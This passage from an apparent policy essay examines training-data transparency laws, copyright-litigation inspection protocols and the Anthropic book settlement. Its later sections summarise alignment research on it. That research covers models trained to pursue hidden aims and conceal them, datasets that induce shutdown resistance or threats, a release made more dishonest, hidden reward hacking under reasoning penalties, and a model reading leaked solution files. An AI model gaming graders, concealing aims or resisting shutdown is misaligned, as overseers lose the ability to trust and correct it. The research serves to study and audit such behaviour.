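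Kochetkov (2026) reviews 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* and reports that rights holders have no routine source of information beyond these disclosures. Kochetkov argues that the documentation required by the EU suits regulators' oversight, not the needs of the people who would act on it. The EU template still has a large advantage over California's approach because comparable documents are easier to search and read in bulk, which would also help resellers and rivals.

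### Three gaps, and how the summaries fare

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of these laws to three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's aims and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between what a law requires and what anyone can make companies do. The impact gap is between publishing information and changing how companies behave.

The posted summaries lack detail. According to a California Senate analysis, transparency was meant to help people identify bias, address false answers and understand privacy and copyright problems. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief defending the law, gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday journeys, which would badly misjudge weekends. A summary as general as OpenAI's would not reveal that problem. The statute requires developers to state whether their datasets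 include protected material, and Google's statement that they "may include" it barely answers the question.

AB 2013 could help answer one safety question, which is whether a developer has removed dangerous material from its training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that removing certain material is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public can't tell whether a developer has done this without some disclosure about the data, and the law's topic on data cleaning seems to call for that disclosure. It would help people worried about misuse more than people looking for unintended aims.

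Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later abandoned random testing. A training summary is harder to check than vitamin content, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it, and an outsider with access only to the model can't prove that the document was absent.

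xAI's conduct is a good test of this gap. The company described its own posting as limited and told the court that full compliance would require more. California declined to rule out enforcement against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), but a penalty of $2,500 would mean nothing to a company of that size unless a court counted a great many violations. The European fines are large enough to matter. They don't solve the problem of checking whether a summary is true.

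Rival companies might do some of the checking of these summaries. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a label that POM considered misleading. Shen and colleagues suggest that AI companies might likewise challenge a competitor's inaccurate summary under California law. Companies would have little reason, though, to challenge vague wording that they also use.

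There is less evidence on the impact gap because the laws are new. Consumers can punish a developer for its data only if another developer does better, but developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can collect. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be penalized for reporting sesame than for omitting it. An AI developer can protect itself in a similar way with a blanket admission that its data may include copyrighted and personal material.

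### Readers of the summaries so far

Most of the documented readers wanted to know how companies were complying with the law. Shen and colleagues compared three summaries for an academic paper. Popular AI, a newsletter, examined OpenAI's and xAI's summaries for creators who wondered whether Grok had been trained on their work. CAIDP links to OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as examples of companies trying to comply. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited xAI's framework in its court brief. S.T.O.P. (2026), a group that opposes surveillance, summarises the brief's argument that xAI had complied "without apparent harm to its business".

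These readers used the summaries as evidence about disclosure, and learned little from them about why any model behaves as it does. CAIDP also asserts that reporters and researchers rely on transparency reports to assess AI risks, but gives no examples. AI researchers do want the information. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which several prominent researchers joined CAIDP in warning that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions used to test it. A safety test is much less convincing if the model trained on it, but a list of broad source types can't show whether it did.

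The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes many other people who might care, including parents, artists and people who ask chatbots for relationship advice. Its most concrete examples are businesses. A hospital supplier might need to know whether a model's data creates a problem under health privacy law, and a financial adviser might worry that a model was trained on inside information about a company. These businesses have money at stake and staff who read compliance documents, so they are more likely than parents to read the disclosures regularly. But they can often ask the developer directly or rely on a contract. The brief notes that some developers already promise to cover customers' costs in intellectual property cases.

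### xAI's lawsuit

Whether the summaries are useful to consumers became a legal question in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, xAI's case against California's attorney general. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend enforcement during the case, but Judge Jesus Bernal denied it on March 4, 2026.

xAI's first claim is that publishing its trade secrets would destroy their value, and that the Constitution forbids the government to take property in this way without compensation. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the company's argument that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". By this account, rivals would benefit from AB 2013 and consumers would not. In its later reply on appeal, xAI added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

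Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued mostly in hypotheticals. The company conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. The ruling leaves the competitor argument open, because the judge found only that xAI had failed to identify what rivals would learn from the summaries, not that rivals would ignore them. A developer might do better if it named a specific dataset and explained its value, or if it challenged a law that opened reward rules or training logs to inspection.

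The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. When a state orders a company to publish something, it compels speech, and American courts apply one of three tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that few laws survive the strictest test. The most lenient applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product. Bernal chose the middle test, which requires a law to directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He reasoned that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech because it helps people compare AI products.

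xAI had questioned whether the information was of any value to consumers. The judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it to evaluate a model. But he added that evidence might later show that high-level summaries have little use in important consumer decisions, and he thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim in the end. Evidence about actual readers could therefore affect whether the law survives. If the main readers turned out to be competitors and copyright lawyers, xAI would have a stronger case that the law doesn't serve the consumers it is supposed to help.

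xAI also called the law too vague because it does not define "dataset". Bernal observed that the company had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* that the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the original case in the meantime, but developers must still publish their summaries.

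A broad ruling for xAI could endanger other disclosure laws, including New York's and Illinois's rules for advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Even a narrow ruling could affect which records legislators try to open. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to demand facts, such as data sources, rather than contested judgments, such as assessments of bias. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required companies to give opinions about harmful content.

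Following this advice would favour copyright owners. A list of sources is factual, while explaining why a model learned to deceive its users requires judgment. A right to inspect existing logs might avoid part of this difficulty because the developer would not have to write anything new, but it would make xAI's trade-secret argument more persuasive.

### Incident reports and itemised lists

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The incident reports are more relevant to alignment than anything AB 2013 requires, because they could describe a model that escaped its developer's control or deceived its operators.

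SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA, so the public can't request them. It also exempts developers' reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year, starting in 2027. Unlike the agency in *Forsham*, the office will hold the records, but it still won't have to release them. California has made summaries of training data public, but not the incident reports that safety researchers would most want.

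A European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI calls for more detailed public documents, with itemised lists of the protected works that developers use. Authors could use these lists much as they would a membership query, but without filing a request. The report does not bind the Commission, and the lists would have the same problem of scale as California's AB 412.

In the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for high-impact models. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that developers would have to provide information about how they train their models and where the data comes from. That wording could cover post-training, which European and Californian summaries largely leave out, but the commission would decide how much detail to require.

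## How copyright owners get to see training data

Lawsuits have already let a few outsiders search a leading AI developer's training data. Copyright owners have brought dozens of cases against AI companies and use discovery to obtain evidence before trial. Their lawyers have seen far more than California or the European Union requires developers to publish, but they can tell almost nobody what they saw.

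The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. The Daily News and other publishers have similar cases in the same court. The inspection rules in these cases are public, so anyone can read how an inspection is supposed to work.

### A visit to the inspection room

The newspapers and OpenAI negotiated the rules, and a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved them in *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024). Each inspector must sign a nondisclosure agreement and qualify under the case's protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence. The newspapers give OpenAI the inspector's name at least five business days before the first visit. On arrival the inspector shows government photo ID and signs a log.

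The data is available during business hours at OpenAI's San Francisco offices or another secure place the company chooses. The inspector works in a locked room on a laptop that connects to the computer holding the data. Lawyers can ask OpenAI to install extra search software, but they must pay for it and normally supply it a week ahead. If given notice, OpenAI must make a reasonable effort to let searches run day and night.

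Inspectors may not bring phones, cameras or storage drives into the room. They take notes on a separate computer and may record file names and the number of matches, but they may not copy any of the training data. OpenAI can watch from outside the room to check that they don't. If the lawyers want a passage for a court filing, they save it in a folder with the exact file and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to hand it over or object, for instance because the request is excessive or "not for a permitted purpose".

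Two other agreements follow the same pattern. Gillotte and Nath's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025), signed by lawyers for Anthropic and for a group of authors, covers Anthropic's data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) covers Microsoft's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
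| What inspectors can search | Data used to train the relevant models | Training data and source code | Data used to post-train OpenAI's models |
| Equipment | Laptop linked to the computer holding the data | Computer with no internet access, loaded with Python and data analysis tools | Secured laptop |
| Notice of a new inspector's name | 5 business days | 3 days | 5 business days |
| Time to answer a request for copies | 7 business days | 5 business days | 7 business days |

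Microsoft's agreement is the closest to what safety researchers would want. It covers only post-training data because Microsoft says it had no part in the other stages, a claim the plaintiffs may still dispute. Anthropic's agreement includes source code, which might include the code that filters data or assigns rewards, but the two sides still had to agree on which files to open.

The Center for Investigative Reporting, the newsroom that won access to federal contractors' diversity figures, is one of the plaintiffs in the Microsoft agreement. Its lawyers can search post-training data, but its reporters presumably can't, because the data is labeled "attorneys' eyes only".

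### Disputes and costs

OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers) for their searches. The newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024). On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased search results from one of the machines. Yadav reported in *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (2024) that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work at significant cost.

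OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* disputes this. The company says the Times had asked for a change to the machine and was wrongly keeping its results on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run the searches again. Whoever was at fault, the inspectors depended on equipment the developer controlled.

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to punish OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they alleged that the company had hidden for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content. O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* quotes the company calling the allegations "blatantly false". If the newspapers are right, OpenAI could answer many membership queries with software it already has. The dispute suggests that a law creating a right to such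 queries should specify what kind of search a developer must run, because outsiders can't tell which tools a developer has.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, as evidence of what the models reproduce. OpenAI says the Times first asked for 1.4 billion of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to supply 20 million with identifying details removed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, along with parts of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. These logs show how people used the models, not how OpenAI trained them. But developers can use conversations in post-training, so a right to inspect post-training data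 would face the same privacy objection OpenAI raised here.

Few owners can afford a lawsuit like this. O'Brien and Noveck report that, according to its financial filings, the Times has spent more than $28 million on its AI cases, including one against Perplexity. The Times' chief executive gave a lower figure, $20 million, in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). Neither figure shows how much the inspections cost. Many other publishers have signed licensing deals with AI companies instead.

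The expense also favours specialists. Lawyers from one firm, Susman Godfrey, signed the inspection agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They use discovery repeatedly, much as information resellers use FOIA.

### A searchable list of 482,460 books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which is also a large test of whether people will check if an AI company has taken their work.

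Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) describes the evidence that lawyers gathered in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic. Anthropic produced more than 80,000 documents, totaling over two million pages, plus hundreds of gigabytes of internal messages and wikis. The lawyers questioned several of the company's founders and the people in charge of pretraining. They also obtained documents from other companies after subpoenaing OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They say that Anthropic revealed only at a late stage that it had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

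In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, which copyright law permits. He let the claim over pirated copies continue, and the company settled that August.

To divide the settlement money, the lawyers and their experts spent thousands of hours matching records from several sources to compile a list of 482,460 books. Anyone can search it on the settlement website. The lawyers argue that the list must be fairly complete, because Anthropic could have added about 17,000 more books at no extra cost, which would have protected it from claims over them. The answer to an ordinary membership query would have no such check on its accuracy.

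The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, not which books it used for training. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The list also leaves out books whose copyright was not registered in time, so an author who finds no match can't tell whether Anthropic never had the book or the owner missed the registration deadline. The court refused several people's requests to add works to the list.

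By April 16, 2026, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the books (91.3%), according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Owners of only 1,802 books had validly opted out. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* puts the typical claim rate in class actions at around 10%.

But the 91.3% is a share of books, and a book counts as claimed if either its author or its publisher files. The Law Reporters' *Thousands of Authors Seek Share of Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reported nearly 120,000 claimants. That is about 24% of the 506,194 potential owners whom the settlement administrator had reached directly. Some of those people probably owned nothing on the list, and authors would still receive their share if their publisher had filed.

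Large owners seem to have made many of the late claims. On March 19 there were 99,450 claims for 264,809 books, fewer than three books per claim. If that count is comparable with the later one, the last 20,000 or so claimants added about 176,000 books, between eight and nine each. The lawyers had said in March that some of the largest owners had yet to file. Companies with big catalogues accounted for a good part of the use, even though the system was built around people's own works.

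The settlement also gave people unusually strong reasons to respond. Each book was worth about $3,000, which authors and publishers often split equally. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, and its online advertisements appeared more than 100 million times. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of November 23, 2026.

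A right to look up one's own work would probably come with no payment and little advertising, so the share of owners who filed a formal request would almost certainly be well below 24%. A simple search page could attract many more people. The settlement website had 1,077,135 unique users by March 19, nearly 11 for every claim. Anyone who used both a phone and a computer may have been counted twice, and some visitors were presumably journalists, lawyers or writers whose books weren't listed, but far more people still visited the site than filed claims.

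### A subpoena without a lawsuit

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners obtain some of this evidence without suing. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House as H.R. 7209 on January 22, 2026. Walter (2026) explains the procedure in *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain*.

A copyright owner would need a good-faith belief that a developer had used their work to train a generative AI model. The owner would swear that they wanted the records only to find out whether this was true, and would use them only to protect their rights. The clerk of a federal court would then issue a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material, or records that identify it with certainty. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. An owner who acted in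 bad faith could face sanctions.

Chen, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that no judge would review the request first. That would save owners a lot of money. They would still need some grounds for suspicion, which a summary published under AB 2013 might supply. The presumption of copying would also give developers a reason to keep good records, since a company that lost track of its data might be unable to answer.

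The procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which lets copyright owners use a clerk's subpoena to make an online service identify someone they accuse of piracy. The recording industry's trade association used these subpoenas to identify people who shared music. In *RIAA v. Verizon* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the subpoenas don't apply to an internet provider that only carries the files. The case is an example of an industry using the procedure through a single organisation, but one case isn't enough to establish who sends most DMCA subpoenas.

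The same could happen under the TRAIN Act. Its supporters include Broadcast Music Inc. and the Copyright Clearance Center, which license works for many owners. Chen expects proof of use to strengthen owners' position in licence negotiations, so these organisations would have a financial reason to check their entire catalogues. Answering requests would cost more than under the DMCA, because an online service only has to look up a customer, whereas an AI developer might have to search trillions of tokens.

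The TRAIN Act would give safety researchers very little, because copyright owners could ask only about their own works. The sworn statement would also make it risky for a novelist to pass the records to a journalist. People who write safety tests may be an exception, since they usually own the copyright in their questions and could ask whether a developer had trained on them. It is unclear whether publishing the answer would count as protecting their rights.

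The bill was still at an early stage when Chen wrote, and Chen thought it risked a veto from a president who favoured deregulation.

### A list of every registered work

California's AB 412 would require developers, from the start, to keep a list of the registered copyrighted works they use in training. The bill stalled in 2025 and was back before the state Senate's privacy committee in June 2026.

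Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), a reprint of Mullin's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains why developers would struggle to compile such a list. Limiting the list to registered works shortens it, but developers would first have to find out which works are registered, and the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of them. Software companies can register code without showing it to the public, and someone who posts a poem on a forum may not say whether they have registered it.

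Mullin also argues that the bill would entrench the largest companies, which can hire compliance teams. The bill covers anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, including hobbyists and nonprofits, although recent amendments exempt universities and government bodies.

Supporters say the bill would give creative workers some leverage against big technology companies. They can partly answer the charge that compliance is impossible by pointing to the *Bartz* list, for which lawyers matched hundreds of thousands of downloaded books to copyright registrations. But that took thousands of hours, even though most published books have standard identification numbers. Photographs and forum posts have no similar identifiers, so Mullin's objection is much stronger for material from the open web.

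His argument that owners already have good remedies is less convincing. He writes that content companies "have no problem" suing. That may be true of a newspaper that can spend $28 million, but an illustrator with one drawing can't do the same.

### What leaves the room

Protective orders keep nearly everything inspectors see from the public. Under the *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), which covers authors' suits against OpenAI, a party can restrict evidence to lawyers if disclosure would create "a substantial risk of serious harm" that milder limits couldn't prevent. The inspection agreements make even the inspectors' own notes confidential. Suing doesn't give a newspaper the right to report what its lawyers find. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through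 discovery.

Courts have also sealed basic facts about datasets. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another case brought by authors, OpenAI offered what it called a 20,000-word solution, but the judge ordered it to give the plaintiffs a complete dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the judge let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record.

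Information mostly becomes public when a judge relies on it in a ruling or unseals a filing. That is how the public learned about Anthropic's pirate libraries and its scanning of purchased books. Some filings in *Bartz* stayed sealed until January 21, 2026, less than three weeks before authors had to decide whether to leave the settlement. Two people objected that this gave them too little time, but the court found that they had enough information from its published rulings. According to the Authors Guild, the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, so nobody will be able to examine them later.

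These revelations mostly concern where the company got its books. The internal messages in *Bartz* may well include notes on failed training runs or strange model behaviour, but the lawyers were looking for evidence of copying and had no reason to search for anything else. A safety researcher could join an inspection as a plaintiff's expert, but they would have to sign the same nondisclosure agreement and could request copies only for use in the case.

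## What open training data and audit experiments show about safety research

Open datasets and audit experiments are better evidence than copyright lawsuits of what a safety researcher could learn from training records. Some developers have published datasets that anyone can download, and people have examined them for many reasons besides copyright. Researchers have also planted unwanted habits in models and tested whether auditors could find them, which shows more directly what kind of access helps.

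### Who has examined open datasets

Journalists and academics carried out the best-known investigations in 2023. Books3 was a collection of pirated books that Meta and other developers had used to train language models. In September 2023 The Atlantic published a search tool covering about 183,000 of the books, so authors could enter their names to check for their work. The tool was in effect a membership query, and the magazine built it without any developer's help.

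The Washington Post worked with the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to study C4, a filtered copy of text from about 15 million websites. The reporters sorted the sites by subject and found the copyright symbol more than 200 million times. They also found a pirate e-book site and two sites that hosted copies of state voter registration records. Readers could look up any website themselves.

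That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, and developers had used it to train image generators. The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, then asked child protection organisations to check the matches. They found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. The nonprofit behind the dataset withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. An accurate summary of the data as captioned images from the public web would not have revealed the abuse material.

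The Allen Institute for AI makes OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights passages in a model's answer that match the training data word for word and shows the documents that contain them. This helps people check facts and see whether a model has repeated its training data. It is less useful for explaining a model's habits, because a model can learn to flatter users, for example, without copying any sentence.

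In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3, another of the institute's models, to study unintended behaviour. They first looked for odd answers from leading commercial models. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 responded with computer code to a message that merely contained a lot of "if" statements. The researchers suspected that the models had learned accidental patterns from post-training data, such as a link between a style of question and a kind of reply.

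They could test this only on Tülu 3, because its developers had released all its training data. They built a tool that finds training examples that might have caused a bad answer, then changed the data to check that the link was causal. Many failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation in one dataset or an unintended interaction between two. Murray and colleagues also used features of the questions in Tülu 3's data to generate test questions for the commercial models, whose own training records are closed.

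In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3's data as a sample of ordinary post-training material to study whether innocent-looking datasets can teach a model bad behaviour.

| Open records | Who used them | Purpose | About alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | The Atlantic, then authors | Finding copyrighted books | No |
| C4 | The Washington Post and the Allen Institute | Finding out which websites models learn from | No |
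| LAION-5B | Stanford researchers | Finding illegal images | No |
| OLMo's training data | The Allen Institute and users of its tool | Tracing answers to matching documents | Mostly no |
| Tülu 3's post-training data | Murray and colleagues | Tracing odd behaviour to its causes | Yes |
| Tülu 3's post-training data | Ye and colleagues | Studying side effects of training | Yes |

Two of these six uses concern alignment. Because the six are prominent or directly relevant cases rather than a survey, they don't show how often people examine open data to study alignment. But they do suggest that people use different types of records for different questions. People with questions about copyright, privacy and illegal content used collections of web pages, books and images, while both alignment studies used post-training data.

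The alignment researchers were also specialists. Murray and colleagues include staff of Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, and members of two research programmes. Ye and colleagues work at the University of California, Berkeley, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. An author could use The Atlantic's tool in a minute, whereas the alignment studies required new software and the ability to train models.

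### Searching for a planted aim

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. Their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describes the best-known experiment on what auditors can discover with different kinds of access.

The hidden aim was to please reward models, the AI systems that developers use to score answers in post-training. The researchers invented 52 biases for these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on made-up documents that described the biases, then trained it to exploit most of them in its answers. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

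The teams did not know any of this. Three of them could inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included studying odd answers, searching text and using tools that look for concepts inside a model. The training data helped because it contained the made-up documents, so anyone who had noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search for an explanation and find one in plain English.

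Four teams are too few to establish how much difference access makes. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. And real training data would rarely contain a written description of the problem an auditor was looking for.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to separating them in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They found that questioning their models revealed nothing unless the auditor had inside knowledge, but an AI model that read small samples of the training data flagged some of the planted examples.

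In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared ways of examining the model itself. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was correct.

| What the AI auditor could use | Share of audits that succeeded |
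|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool for generating varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Other tools for inspecting the models' internals did better than the honesty tool, but all did worse than the best prompting tools. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use a tool or could not tell useful evidence from noise, so access to more information didn't guarantee a better audit. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

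The results also depended heavily on how the model had learned the hidden behaviour. Audits using the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool gave little advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of concealment training. Anthropic's 2025 model also learned partly from documents, so it may have been easier to audit than a model that developed a bad behaviour during ordinary post-training.

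None of the set-ups in *AuditBench* gave the auditor the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues have released that data, so someone could repeat the audits with it and measure how much it helps. For now, the case for opening training data to auditors depends on one experiment with four teams and one with small samples.

### Side effects that readers miss

Even a complete copy of the data may not be enough, because harmless-looking examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general, and that training on outdated names for birds could make it answer as if it were living in the 19th century. Ye and colleagues knew of only a few dozen datasets with such side effects, so they built a system to produce more.

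The researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening users and acting distressed. An AI system wrote or selected sets of about 150 questions and answers, and the researchers trained a small model on each set to see whether the behaviour became more common. It did for 6,575 sets. The questions in one of these were everyday requests unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

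The researchers then asked machine learning specialists to read a selection of 64 datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants whose answers counted were right in 63% of cases, and a leading AI model was right in 86%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because many datasets caused several behaviours. Under a stricter rule that accepted only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause, the specialists scored 21%, the AI model 57% and random guessing 12.5%.

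Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to human auditors. The specialists spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually looked at only ten examples. The datasets also came from a process that favoured surprising ones, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. But a real auditor would not have a list of eight possible answers to choose from. The AI model's 86% also overstates its ability, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually chose resisting shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

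*From Data to Behavior* (2026), a paper about predicting unintended behaviour before training, claims that neither people nor leading AI models can effectively spot the harmful signals in some datasets. Ye and colleagues' results, however, suggest that AI models have some ability to spot them, though not enough to clear a dataset as safe.

The problem has already affected a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data meant to teach business skills, but the data made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues report that the effect came to light after the model's release, and that Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had all the records and still missed the problem at first, so an outsider who read the same data before the release would probably have missed it too. Access to the data would have been much more useful after users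 noticed the dishonesty, because investigators would have had a specific behaviour to explain, as the Tamiflu researchers had a specific claim to test.

Besides reading the data, an auditor could train a small model on it to predict its effects. In the same study, 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five of the other models the researchers tried, including one about eight times larger than the original. Among the most surprising datasets, 53% did. These tests used short datasets and models far smaller than commercial ones, and some effects did not reappear when the researchers trained the same model again. Still, the method could catch problems that no reader would notice, if the auditor could take away a copy of the data or train a model where the data was held.

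### What reward rules and logs add

Some problems come from how a model is trained rather than from its data. In one small Google training run, for example, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) attributes the rise to Google accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model was more likely to be penalized if it wrote down its plan to cheat, so the training encouraged it to cheat without mentioning it.

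The model was taking more shortcuts even as openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. Someone who saw only that fall might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. An inspector would have needed both the reasoning and the solutions to see the increase, and access to the reasoning alone could have been worse than no access.

The passage Cheng reproduced from Google's report also describes a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the system that applied the penalty. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which Google took as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning had caused the fall in the other run. If both runs used the same problems, a summary of the training data would have been identical for both. The summaries that California and the European Union require would not have revealed the mistake, however detailed their lists of sources, and neither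 would a full copy of the problems.

| Record of the Google run | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dataset summary | Where the training problems came from |
| Full set of training problems | What the model had to solve |
| Reward rules and code | That the penalty covered the written reasoning |
| The model's reasoning and solutions throughout training | That it increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them |
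| The same records from the comparison run | That the penalty was the likely cause |

Google found the effect by analyzing a run it had already completed, so the discovery depended on saved logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends keeping a record of what a model does during training for this reason. When a model learns to exploit a reward rule, its score goes up, so developers can't detect the problem from the score. In the guide's example, a model kept running searches without basing its answers on the results, and this looked productive until someone read the logs. Developers can also return to old logs with questions they hadn't thought of at the time.

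Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much more a developer can learn from these logs than from a description of its data. The section on training data lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, a description that would fit almost any commercial language model. Later in the document, Anthropic reports what the model did during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards.

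In about 0.1% of these attempts, the model speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or wondered whether the task was a trap. It also recovered solutions from files that the task's designers had mistakenly left accessible. Anthropic called the speculation a concerning trend, although it found no increase in bad behaviour as a result.

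Outsiders can't check that conclusion without the logs. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare a draft of its alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review noted that no evaluation specifically tested for attempts to game training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. A researcher with access to the logs could try to make those measurements.

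Post-training records are likely to matter more for alignment than lists of sources, because they show which behaviour the developer rewarded and how the model responded. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes post-training as the main stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. Pretraining data still matters for some safety questions, such as whether a developer removed dangerous material or whether a model was trained on a safety test.

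### Reading millions of examples

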